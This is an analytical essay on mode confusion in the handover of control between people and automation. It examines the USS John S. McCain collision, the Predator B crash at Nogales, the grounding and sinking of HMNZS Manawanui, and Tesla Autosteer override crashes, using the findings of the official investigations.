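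Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that in the normal mode, computer-assisted manual, sailors at both stations had to press a button to transfer steering. In backup manual mode, the system automatically offered control to every other steering station, and sailors at any of them could take it without agreement from the first. The system was designed this way so that sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for a reply if an attack destroyed the bridge.

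At 4:36 a.m. the captain ordered the helmsman to switch the steering to backup manual mode. He had reason to distrust the automation, which had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about the steering, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. He told the NTSB that backup manual gave "a more direct form of communication" with the steering. Soule writes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post based on the official reports, that the written guidance named computer-assisted manual as the normal mode, but that crews of similar ships also often used backup manual.

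The captain therefore chose the mode he thought safer, but it lacked the safeguard that his crew would need 45 minutes later. He knew which mode he had ordered but apparently did not know everything it allowed. Miller and colleagues found that the danger was not clear to the Navy either.

### From the order to the collision

At about 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time. He ordered the crew to leave steering at the helm and move throttle control to the lee helm. The McCain was doing 18.6 knots and overtaking the Alnic MC, which was doing 9.6.

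The table follows the Navy's timeline. A falling heading means that the ship is turning left, towards the tanker.

| Time (a.m.) | Heading (degrees) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | About 230 | The lee helm takes control of steering, and the rudders move to the centre. |
| 5:20:47 | – | The lee helm takes control of the port (left) propeller shaft. |
| 5:21:00 | 229 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering to the officer of the deck. The tanker is about 580 yards away. |
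| 5:22:04 | 216 | The lee helm takes control of the starboard (right) shaft. |
| 5:22:07 | – | After an order to slow to 10 knots, only the port shaft slows. |
| 5:22:45 | – | The second-in-command notices that the ship is not slowing as expected. The captain orders 5 knots. |
| 5:23:01 | 194 | After steering takes control of the rudders. |
| 5:23:16 | – | The helm takes them back. |
| 5:23:24 | 183 | The lee helmsman finally matches the throttles. |
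| 5:23:27 | – | After steering takes the rudders again. |
| 5:23:44 | 177 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn. |
| 5:23:58 | – | The tanker's bow strikes the destroyer's port side. |

Nobody has established who transferred control of the steering. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate who supervised them each denied touching any control that would have done it. The system's logs showed no malfunction. The NTSB concluded that somebody had probably used the lee helm station to take control of steering while trying to transfer thrust.

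The sources also disagree about the order of events. Soule, in *HRO 9j Collision at Sea*, says the crew transferred the port shaft first and steering a few seconds later. The Navy puts steering first, which would fit a sailor who picked steering from a menu by mistake and then picked the shaft he wanted, but that is a guess. Either way, the crew transferred two functions when they meant to transfer only one.

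The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to keep the ship on course in a current. When steering transferred to the lee helm, the rudders centred, which was enough to start the ship drifting left.

### What the bridge team believed

The helmsman moved the wheel slightly each way, and the ship did not respond. Either the steering had failed or another station had control of it, and the wheel would have felt the same in both cases. He called out a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do.

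He could have learned which it was from his screen. The helm and the lee helm each displayed the name of the station in control in a small box, in green text only a little larger than ordinary print. Soule notes that both boxes would have shown the lee helm as the station in control, but none of the three sailors reported seeing this.

The officers accepted the helmsman's report. They had the crew switch to standby steering units and sent sailors to after steering, both sensible responses to a breakdown. After so many steering alerts, a breakdown seemed plausible. The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand naval ship lost in 2024, also mistook a mode for a failure.

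The crew could have regained steering quickly without knowing what had gone wrong. The helm had a large red button, the emergency override to manual, which transferred steering from any other station to the one where it was pressed. Pressing this button was the first step in the written procedure for a loss of steering. The NTSB found that pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

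Nobody pressed the button then, because two people had different false beliefs about it. The helmsman, like many others in the crew, thought it would send steering to the back of the ship. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, told investigators that she skipped this step because steering was already in backup manual mode.

She had been right about the mode until 5:20:39, when, by the Navy's timeline, the lee helm took control in computer-assisted mode. The transfer changed the steering mode as well as the station, so her belief was out of date, as the crew's had been at Bangalore. She also didn't fully understand the button, which did more than select manual steering. Even in backup manual, pressing it would have returned control to the helm.

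The mode change may also have made the transfer harder to undo. In computer-assisted mode, both stations normally had to agree to a transfer. If that rule applied, the helmsman could now take steering back on his own only with the red button.

The mistaken belief about the button caused more trouble two minutes later. Sailors in after steering pressed their own red button and got control of the rudders. Somebody on the bridge then tried to help them by pressing the button at the helm, believing that it sent control aft, but this took the steering away from them. Control moved between stations three times in 26 seconds.

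### The throttles that were no longer linked

The McCain had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle on the touch screen. The crew normally kept the throttles "ganged", or linked, so that moving one also moved the other. Linked and unlinked are modes in the strict sense, because sliding one throttle back slows both shafts when the throttles are linked but only one when they are unlinked.

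The crew could transfer control of only one shaft at a time, and transferring the first automatically unlinked the two. The boatswain's mate had transferred only the port shaft when the report of lost steering interrupted him. Someone transferred the starboard shaft more than a minute later. The lee helmsman said he did it, but the helmsman remembered doing it himself with advice from the boatswain's mate.

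When the order came to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman pulled back the port throttle. The throttles were not linked, so only the port shaft's ordered speed fell, from 87 revolutions a minute to 44. The starboard shaft stayed at 87, and its greater thrust turned the ship further left. He told investigators that he remembered ticking the box to link the throttles, but the Navy and the NTSB both found that they had stayed separate, so if he did tick it, the change did not take effect.

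The Navy's headings give a rough estimate of how much this mattered. The ship turned about 12 degrees in the minute before the port shaft slowed and about 33 degrees in the next 80 seconds, roughly twice the rate. The turn was already getting slightly faster, so the throttles probably don't account for the whole difference.

The officers missed the cause of the turn, although the propeller speeds were displayed on the bridge. NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read them from almost anywhere on its bridge. The McCain's captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while his ship swung left. He and his second-in-command kept looking at the steering, which had given them trouble for months.

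### Screens, training and sleep

The NTSB found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. It preferred physical throttles because they give "both immediate and tactile feedback" (quoted in Task & Purpose). A difference in angle between two levers is easy to notice, even in the dark. For ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, journalists had a modeller build a replica of the consoles from manuals and photographs, and found it was easy to miss which station had the steering and whether the shafts were linked.

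The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another. The Navy's operating instructions lacked steps for moving engine control and did not warn that some actions unlinked the throttles. The technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator meant.

The sailors had little practice to make up for this. The helmsman had been in the Navy for about six months, had steered the ship alone six times, and remembered splitting the controls once or twice. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser without the new system. Singapore's investigators also drew attention to these loans, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. Sailors could qualify on the McCain without demonstrating a transfer of control. The chief petty officer who trained them had himself received between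 30 minutes and an hour of instruction.

Most of the people on the bridge were also tired. The 14 of them had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24, and the NTSB singled out the lee helmsman as acutely fatigued. Several officers had advised the captain to call up the Navy's larger, more specialised team for entering port, but he waited until 6 a.m., partly to give his sailors another hour of sleep. That team would have included a master helmsman and a qualified engineer at the lee helm. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely with that team in place, which seems right, since more experienced people would have filled both seats at the console.

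### How the Navy and the NTSB divided the blame

The Navy found that the collision resulted "primarily from complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). It listed poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. The Navy charged the captain with homicide but dropped that charge. He and the chief petty officer responsible for training pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also removed five commanders above the captain, four of them admirals.

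The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed three contributing factors: the crew's failure to follow the procedure for lost steering, their loss of situation awareness and the use of backup manual mode. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) described a crew that the Navy had failed long before the collision.

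The NTSB's weighting is more convincing on the mode confusion. A conscientious sailor who had learned everything the McCain required could still have been unable to transfer the throttles between consoles correctly, because neither the qualification nor the manual covered the procedure. "Complacency" also fits badly with a captain who had been on the bridge since 1:15 a.m. and distrusted his steering system so much that he avoided its normal mode.

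The Navy's argument about the timing is stronger. The captain changed the controls without warning, at night, while overtaking another ship at close quarters, and the NTSB agreed that this increased the risk. Soule adds that the officer of the deck would normally decide when to carry out such an order, and he complains that both reports cover the buttons in more detail than that decision.

The McCain's captain gave a reasonable order when he tried to split steering and speed between two sailors. After the collision, the Navy instructed every destroyer captain to do the same whenever they used the system. In those instructions, the Navy warned of "inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". A year later, it required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

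### The return of physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reported that Admiral Galinis called this "probably the number-one feedback from the fleet". Galinis also said that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it.

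According to Fierce Sensors' *Navy ditches modern touchscreen helm control for physical throttle in some destroyers*, the Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020, on one ship already in service and one new ship. As of the end of 2019, it intended to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years, which would also get simplified touch screens. Miller and colleagues found that some officers were worried about the slow pace.

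Physical throttles would help with the mismatched thrust in the second half of the accident, because a sailor who pulls back one of two levers can see and feel that the other has stayed forward. The throttles would do little about the confusion over steering in the first half. The McCain's helmsman already had a physical wheel, and by turning it he could learn only that it had stopped working. To find out where control had gone, he would have had to read the small green text or hear it from the sailor next to him.

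### The lever that could cut off the fuel

The crash of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, shows that physical levers can also cause problems when control moves between consoles. US Customs and Border Protection was using the drone to patrol the southern border when it crashed at about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006. Nobody was injured.

The crew flew the Predator from a ground control station at an Army airfield in Arizona. The NTSB's narrative, copied in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, describes two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, and a second person, typically a Border Patrol agent, operated its camera from the other. Both consoles had the same levers, including one called the condition lever.

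The condition lever's function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft. The table is based on an NTSB passage that alph2z (2007) quoted on a pilots' forum.

| Lever position | At the console flying the aircraft | At the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris where it is |
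| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle because that kept the picture steady. But that position would stop the engine if the console was switched to flying the aircraft.

That night the pilot's console locked up, as the consoles had done repeatedly before, and the pilot switched control to the other one. The checklist required the pilot to first match the levers on the new console to those on the old one. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the pilot did not use the checklist and told investigators about being in a "hurry". The second console's lever was in the middle position, which had been locking the iris. As soon as that console took control, the same position shut the fuel valve, and the engine stopped.

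In its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. Customs and Border Protection had allowed this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the station. The NTSB also cited the unresolved lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures. FlightGlobal had reported within weeks of the crash that operator error was to blame.

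The failure to use the checklist deserves some of the blame, because using it would have saved the aircraft. But the design relied on a pilot remembering an extra step when a console had just failed and time seemed short. Customs and Border Protection's practice was also for an avionics technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist before a switch, but nobody did so that night.

It is less certain that the pilot was confused about the mode, since the pilot had ordered the switch and knew which console was taking over. The pilot may not have realised that the lever would now control the fuel, which would be mode confusion because it is a mistake about what the active mode does. Or the pilot may have known this and forgotten to look at the lever, which would be a lapse of memory. The published findings fit both explanations. In either case, leaving the lever in the middle was a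 mode error in the looser sense that a setting suited to the camera was wrong for the engine.

### Taking control and losing it

In most of the earlier cases, the mode changed for everyone at once. When the autothrottle at San Francisco went into HOLD, the change applied to both pilots and appeared on both displays. A transfer of control affects two people differently, because one console gains control and another loses it. A sailor at the first console can cause this without the sailor at the second doing anything.

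The person taking control usually notices a transfer more easily, because he has just pressed something and can expect a result. The person losing control may have no cue until he next tries to use his controls. On the McCain, however, the lee helmsman did not know that he had the steering. Only the helmsman had evidence of the transfer, and it was equally consistent with a broken rudder. In Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, Navy instructors later described the confusion as being about "who had control of what".

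Sometimes a transfer of control does coincide with a fault. In 2023 the crew of a cargo ship moved steering from one side of the bridge to the centre, and the rudder swung hard to port, contrary to the helmsman's actions. MarineLink reported that the master regained control after about a minute with the emergency override, but too late to avoid hitting a moored ship. This is a good argument for teaching crews to use the override first and look for the cause afterwards, since the override would also have worked if the cause had been a transfer that nobody had noticed.

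The person taking control also has to find out how the new console is set. At Nogales, the lever was already at fuel cutoff. On the McCain, the helmsman in after steering took control of the rudders at 5:23:27, 31 seconds before the collision, without checking the rudder angle set on his console, which was 33 degrees left. This was almost exactly the same omission as the Predator pilot's. The rudders began to swing towards the tanker, and sailors on the bridge saw them reach 15 degrees left before he reversed them.

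A checklist can require people to match the settings by hand, but software could be more reliable. It could block an ordinary transfer until the two consoles' settings match, or keep the previous command active until the new operator moves a control. Under the second rule, the McCain would have kept its few degrees of right rudder when control moved to the lee helm, and the Predator's engine would have kept running. That rule would need an exception for cases where the previous console's last command was the problem.

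Requiring both stations to agree solves the other half of the problem, because nobody can lose control without pressing a button to give it up. A destroyer can't rely on this alone, because a hit on the bridge may leave nobody to press the button. But the system can still alert the helmsman when another station takes control without his consent. He would have understood a loud tone at the helm and the words "LEE HELM HAS STEERING" in a second or two, and could have asked the sailor beside him to give steering back.

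## The loss of HMNZS Manawanui in 2024

On the evening of 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui ran onto a reef off the south coast of Upolu, in Samoa. The ship was on autopilot and its thrusters were working, but the officers on the bridge thought the thrusters had failed. They had mistaken a mode for a breakdown, as the bridge team of USS John S. McCain had done in 2017.

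All 75 people on board got off safely, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day. It was the first ship New Zealand's navy had lost at sea since the Second World War, according to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship off Samoan coast*. Crisp (2026), in *Court Martial for Manawanui officers*, put the loss at NZ$77 million, with another NZ$32 million set aside for the clean-up.

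The official account is the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*. A court of inquiry is a panel that collects evidence for the military but does not try anyone. This one heard 64 witnesses.

### In hand and on autopilot

The Manawanui had two azimuth thrusters near its stern. These are propeller units that swivel, so the crew steers by changing the direction of the thrust. To stop quickly, the crew swivels both thrusters to push the ship backwards and increases power.

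When the ship was "in hand", the officer of the watch, who was in charge of the ship, set the angle and power of the thrusters from controls on the bridge. On autopilot, a computer kept the ship on a chosen heading. The autopilot had its own button, and a photograph published by Boating New Zealand shows it on the bridge with the thruster controls.

The voyage data recorder stored the bridge's commands to each thruster and the thruster's response. It apparently did not record the mode, so the court inferred it from the thruster angles, with help from an officer who knew the ship well. In hand steering, both thrusters swivelled as commanded. On autopilot, the starboard thruster steered while the port one stayed pointing fore and aft. If the bridge commanded a turn and neither thruster followed, that was also a sign of autopilot.

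The evidence for the mode is stronger here than at Strasbourg, where investigators also had to infer it from recorded movements. The thrusters started following the bridge's demands again within about 20 seconds of the crew switching the autopilot off. The court heard competing evidence about the cause, but a mechanical fault is unlikely to have cleared by itself at that moment.

### From the last turn to the reef

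The crew was mapping uncharted water near Sinalei Reef before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders in Samoa. They worked in lanes, turning at the end of each. According to the court, the ship switched between autopilot and hand steering four times in nine minutes.

At 6:11 p.m. the officer of the watch turned the ship right, under manual steering, onto a heading of 340 degrees, a little west of north and towards the land. He meant to turn right again and go back east. About two minutes later the ship went onto autopilot. The court's timeline includes no spoken order or announcement of this change.

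| Time (p.m.) | On the bridge | The ship |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:13:08 | – | The autopilot is on and holding 340 degrees. |
| 6:13:36 | The officer of the watch and his supervisor discuss machinery breakdown drills. | – |
| 6:14:47 | The officer of the watch demands a turn to starboard. | The thrusters do not follow. |
| 6:15:29 | He demands a larger angle and raises power from 40 to about 50 per cent. | The heading stays the same. |
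| 6:15:53 | He demands 90 degrees and about 75 per cent power. | The heading stays the same. |
| 6:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard". | – |
| 6:16:43 | He orders both thrusters astern at 80 per cent. | The thrusters do not swivel to the ordered angle. |
| 6:17:00 | He raises power to 100 per cent. | The thrusters are still driving the ship ahead. |
| 6:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge. | – |
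| 6:17:59 | The captain says to turn instead of going astern. | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots. |
| 6:18:23 | The officer of the watch says he has shut the engines down. | Both thrusters drop to zero. |
| 6:19:30 | – | The ship is almost stationary on the reef. |
| 6:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot. | The thrusters soon respond again. |

The demand at 6:14:47 was a mode error. The same use of the controls had turned the ship three and a half minutes earlier, when it was being steered manually. The officer of the watch had most likely engaged the autopilot himself and then forgotten it was on, which is the first of the five routes to a false belief.

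The court called this "a loss of awareness" that the ship was in autopilot. Dekker and Hollnagel object that such phrases only rename what happened, but here the recording has separate evidence of what people believed. The officers talked as if the thrusters had failed, and when the autopilot was switched off, someone told the captain, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

### Why the ship sped up

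The Manawanui was doing about 6 knots at 6:15 and almost 11 when it hit the reef. The recorded demands suggest that the officer of the watch sped the ship up by trying to turn and stop it. On autopilot, the thrusters supplied the power set on the bridge but did not follow the angle. An order to go astern combined a new angle with more power, so it pushed the ship faster along its old heading, as did each harder attempt to turn.

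The energy of a moving ship rises with the square of its speed, so the extra speed made a large difference:

(10.7 ÷ 6)² ≈ 3.2

The ship therefore hit the reef with about three times the energy it would have had at 6 knots. If its speed rose steadily from 6:15:29, it covered about 640 metres before it grounded. Covering that distance at 6 knots would have given the crew roughly another minute.

The A300 at Nagoya had a similar flaw, because a pilot could overpower the elevator while the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. The Manawanui's controls would have been safer if the autopilot had disabled them completely instead of leaving only the power control working.

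### Why it looked like a thruster failure

The crew had reasons to suspect the thrusters. A defect in one had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day. The officer of the watch and his supervisor had been discussing breakdown drills about 70 seconds before the ship first failed to turn. The first symptom was also ambiguous, because a thruster's ordered and actual angles differ both when it is stuck and when an autopilot is steering.

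Some of the signs fitted an engaged autopilot better than a mechanical fault. Both thrusters stopped responding to commands at the same moment, which would be unusual for two separate mechanical faults, though a fault in shared controls could cause it. The ship also held a heading of 340 degrees in a wind of 20 to 25 knots, whereas a ship without steering would probably have wandered. But the officer of the watch was trying to change the heading, so to him a steady heading looked like a failure.

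Once he had settled on a thruster failure, the people who came to help started from the same diagnosis. When the captain arrived, he told her that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping. She had 39 seconds before the grounding and asked about steering and speed. After the grounding, someone selected backup control for both thrusters and reported no response. The officer of the watch had already shut down the engines, which may have made the lack of response even less informative.

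In the court's timeline, nobody suggests that the autopilot might be the problem until 6:27:34, when someone asks about taking the ship "out of auto". That was almost 13 minutes after the first failed turn.

### The first step of the drill

The ship had a written drill for a thruster failure, on one of the cards the navy provides for emergencies on the bridge. Motley (2025), a brigadier at Defence Force headquarters, released the version from the navy's navigation manual in answer to an information request. After announcing the breakdown, the crew should do the following:

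1. Take the ship in hand and test control of the thruster.
2. If it cannot be steered, take all thrust off it.
3. If the thrust will not go to zero, stop the thruster, using the emergency stop button if necessary.
4. Steer with the other thruster, or bring the ship to a stop if both are affected.

The first step on the card for thruster failure, taking manual control, would have exposed and corrected the mistake even if the officers did not suspect the autopilot. If the autopilot was on, this step would have given the bridge control of the thrusters, and the supposed fault would have disappeared. If a thruster really had failed, the crew would have lost a second or two.

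The second step would also have helped, because it reduces thrust and the officer of the watch was increasing it. He seems to have gone almost straight to the third step. He called "emergency shutdown" at 6:17:03, but thrust did not drop to zero until 80 seconds later, after the ship had grounded.

The court counted the failure to follow the card as a direct cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it. This finding is convincing for 6:15:57, when the officer of the watch reported no steering and the ship had two minutes left, but less certain for the moment the captain arrived, when the reef was only about 200 metres away.

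The crew had planned to practise engineering breakdown drills late that morning. They didn't, because the ship was too close to the reef.

### Training, supervision and haste

The court named three direct causes: the ship was heading towards land, the crew did not realise the autopilot was on, and they wrongly concluded that the thrusters had failed and then did not follow the card. The court also listed twelve contributing factors, which it defined as things that made the accident more likely.

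Training is the factor most directly related to the mode confusion. The navy requires a "platform endorsement", a certificate that an officer understands a particular ship's systems, procedures and handling. Neither the captain nor the supervisor had one for the Manawanui, and the supervisor had not completed all the courses on azimuth thrusters. The officer of the watch had one, but the court found that he had been ineligible for it because he had not taken the required courses. The navy had no authoritative list of the qualifications needed for each post on the ship, so officers had received different training.

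The supervisor was on the bridge to provide a second opinion but did not know the ship well enough to give a useful one. The navy had never clearly defined the role, although people generally took it to mean overseeing safety during a survey. When the ship would not turn, the supervisor suggested using the bow thruster and turning the other way, and agreed when the officer of the watch proposed going astern, all of which were responses to a loss of steering.

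The officer of the watch told the court that a question from the supervisor had distracted him. The court thought the question should not have distracted him, but added that the supervisor could have chosen a better moment to ask it. The court also found that time pressure, which proper planning could have avoided, had affected the survey. It ruled out fatigue as a cause.

Other factors explain why the ship was so near a reef. The officer in charge of the survey was doing that job for the first time and was not qualified to plan it. Her team had weeks of notice but produced no written plan, and the crew had not loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the ship's electronic chart system. An alarm on the chart display sounded from 6:15:20, but nobody on the recording commented on it.

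The navy's instructions were missing in some places and contradictory in others. The ship had never completed a work-up, the period of training and assessment that prepares a crew for operations. The court also found no evidence that the navy had ever approved the ship for survey work. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the head of the navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, described a gap between "work as imagined and work as done".

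### The bridge equipment

The court found no evidence of a loss of power or a failure of steering or control, and it concluded that the ship's condition had not contributed to the grounding. Divers recovered hard drives from the navigation system, but technicians could not extract usable data from them in time. The court also had no evidence that this system was defective.

That settles whether the equipment broke, but not whether it was well designed. Controls that pass on the user's power setting but discard the direction setting can work exactly as designed and still mislead the user. The court's recommendations cover risk management, procedures, training, survey work, lifesaving equipment and staff shortages, but not the thruster controls or the autopilot.

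This looks like an omission. A warning that sounded whenever the crew demanded a large turn on autopilot could have alerted them at 6:14:47 that the autopilot was on, which they didn't work out until 6:27. The autopilot could also have disengaged when the officer of the watch demanded 90 degrees, much as Airbus's modified autopilot disconnects when a pilot pushes hard. Somebody might then disengage it by accidentally knocking the controls, but small demands need not disengage it.

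### What the final report changed

The court produced an interim report within two months. The navy published the report's main findings in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). The court later obtained better data from the voyage recorder and warned that its final report might differ.

The interim account put the turn onto 340 degrees at about 6:15 and said that the ship had "remained in autopilot", which could suggest that the crew made the turn on autopilot and never took control. According to the final report, the crew made the turn four minutes earlier, under manual control, before the autopilot was engaged. The officer of the watch's belief that the ship was under manual control was therefore only about 100 seconds out of date when he first tried to turn away from the land.

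The other correction reduced the distance the ship travelled after first touching the reef from 635 metres to 365. The earlier figure probably had two digits swapped. The ship came almost to rest 91 seconds after the first impact, so covering 635 metres would have required an average speed of more than 13 knots, faster than it was going when it hit. The two positions in the final report are about 310 metres apart in a straight line.

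### No single root cause

The court considered looking for a root cause, which it defined as the single cause, or one of a few, from which all the others stem. Removing a root cause should prevent the accident from happening again. The court decided against this approach because focusing on one or two causes would have obscured how the many factors in a complex system interacted. It noted that New Zealand's civilian accident investigators also seem to avoid root causes in their recent work.

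The loss of the Manawanui supports this decision. The autopilot was on for much of the survey and did no harm, so the fact that it was on explains little. It became dangerous when the ship was pointing at a reef half a mile away, under an officer who had missed some of his training and a supervisor who could not correct him. The ship might well have survived if only one of these conditions had been present.

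The list of twelve factors is unranked, so it does not show which one is most important to fix. The court thought that even complete survey procedures might not have changed the outcome, because the person following them would still have been unqualified.

### Three officers charged

The navy's public statements gave more weight to individuals. In November 2024 Golding attributed the grounding to "a series of human errors" and said a separate disciplinary process would have to follow. The court had no power to find anyone guilty, but the law required it to report possible offences, and it recommended a preliminary investigation. In May 2025 the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) told an information requester that it had made no decisions on discipline.

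Ten months later, on 2 March 2026, the New Zealand Defence Force announced charges against three officers in *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026). They face a court martial under the Armed Forces Discipline Act. The announcement did not name them, but reporters who saw the charge sheet described the allegations in Newstalk ZB's *Commander Yvonne Gray and two other Navy officers charged over sinking of Manawanui* (2026).

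| Officer | Charge | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Officer of the watch | Negligently causing a ship to be lost | Turning towards a reef about half a nautical mile ahead, and not disengaging the autopilot in time |
| Supervisor | Negligently permitting a ship to be lost | Not supervising the officer of the watch properly |
| Captain | Negligently permitting a ship to be lost or, alternatively, negligently failing to perform a duty | Being away from the bridge within a nautical mile of a known reef |
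| Captain | Negligently failing to perform a duty | Not ensuring an appropriate plan for the risks of the survey |

Only the first charge is about the mode. A person can't decide to switch off an autopilot without knowing it is on, so the prosecution will presumably have to show that he should have checked. The card supports the prosecution's case because the first action on it was to take manual control of the ship. The defence can point to the court of inquiry's finding that the navy had endorsed him for this ship without the training the endorsement required.

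The charges against the captain concern how little room the ship had for a mistake, and depend much less on what anyone believed about the autopilot. At 6 knots, another half nautical mile of open water would have given the crew five more minutes.

All three accused served on the ship, but several of the twelve factors, such as the missing list of qualifications and the confusion over which tasks the navy had approved, involved people ashore. A court martial has to decide whether each officer was negligent, so it is poorly suited to correcting failures ashore. A conviction also would not mean that the court of inquiry was wrong not to name a root cause.

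Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui incident* reports that the captain, Commander Yvonne Gray, denies the charges, according to her barrister. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and a court martial can also dismiss an officer or take away rank or seniority. Bill Hodge, a retired law professor who has served on courts martial, said in Samoa News' *Naval officers charged over HMNZS Manawanui sinking* that the case must be unprecedented because New Zealand had never lost a ship like this in peacetime.

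None of the three had entered a plea when the navy laid the charges, and the New Zealand Defence Force had not set a date or place for the trial. Its announcement still read that way in August 2026, and the case has apparently not yet come to trial.

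## Drivers of partly automated cars

A partly automated car has several functions that can stop independently. Cruise control maintains speed and distance to the car ahead, a steering function keeps the car in its lane, and emergency braking is a last resort. If the steering function stops while cruise control continues, control of the steering returns to the driver, who may not realize it because the car can feel much the same for a second or two. On USS John S. McCain, control of the steering similarly moved to another console without the crew noticing.

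Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented example. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, so the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for the driving. The table shows how one function can be on while the other is off.

| What the driver does | Cruise control | Autosteer |
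|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer | Stays on | Switches off |
| Does the same with the "single-pull" setting, which Tesla added in a recall | Switches off | Switches off |
| Presses the accelerator lightly | Stops controlling the speed until the driver lets go | Stays on |

Tesla recalled two million cars to address several problems, including the one in the top row. The situation in the bottom row was at issue in a lawsuit over a death in Florida.

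### Crashes after Autosteer switched off

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles. Over the next two years it reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the results. The agency set aside 377 of the crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. Of the remaining 579, it classed 111 (19 per cent) as "inadvertent steering override".

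In these crashes the driver had turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without meaning to or without realising it. Cruise control stayed on, and the car left its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of the cases in detail and found that 43 of the cars crashed less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA had to infer from data logs and video that the overrides were accidental, and it also thought the drivers had not been paying enough attention. Most of these crashes probably involved both problems, since an attentive driver would have seen the car drifting. But a driver who heard "Autosteer is off" at the moment of the override would surely have steered, so mode confusion is a fair description.

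Mode confusion explains the largest group of crashes much less well. In 211 cases a Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or object in its path. NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. Most of these drivers presumably knew that Autopilot was on, because they had switched it on and it was still working. Telling them it was on would not have made them look up. They were inattentive, or they trusted the car to deal with whatever was ahead.

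Inattention was also far more deadly in these data. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people, whereas NHTSA recorded no deaths in the 111 override crashes and one injury in the 55 it studied closely. NHTSA may have missed many minor override crashes, though, because Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes.

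Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but pulling too hard on it switched Autosteer off. Autosteer also resisted drivers' attempts to steer, which NHTSA thought could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The systems NHTSA tested from other manufacturers let drivers steer, suspending lane centring while they did so and resuming it automatically afterwards.

That is probably better for a driver who wants to move over slightly to avoid a pothole, but it introduces an indirect mode change, so the driver has to know when the car has taken the steering back. A mistake about this is usually less dangerous than the Tesla error, because a driver who thinks he is still steering will keep his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road.

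### The 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States with Autosteer. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that a crash was more likely if drivers "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". The report also covers drivers who are not ready to intervene or who use Autosteer where it works poorly. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, so the report's wording is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers thought.

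The remedy was a five-part software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, only one part dealt with mode confusion. It let drivers choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of a stalk instead of the previous double pull. With the single-pull setting, an accidental steering override cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, which is meant to alert the driver to steer.

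This is sensible because the driver can feel the car slowing without looking at a screen. Airline crews also tend to discover a wrong mode from the aircraft's behavior rather than the display. But Tesla made the setting optional and left it off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Two otherwise identical Teslas can therefore respond differently to the same tug on the wheel, and someone who borrows one needs to know whether the setting is on.

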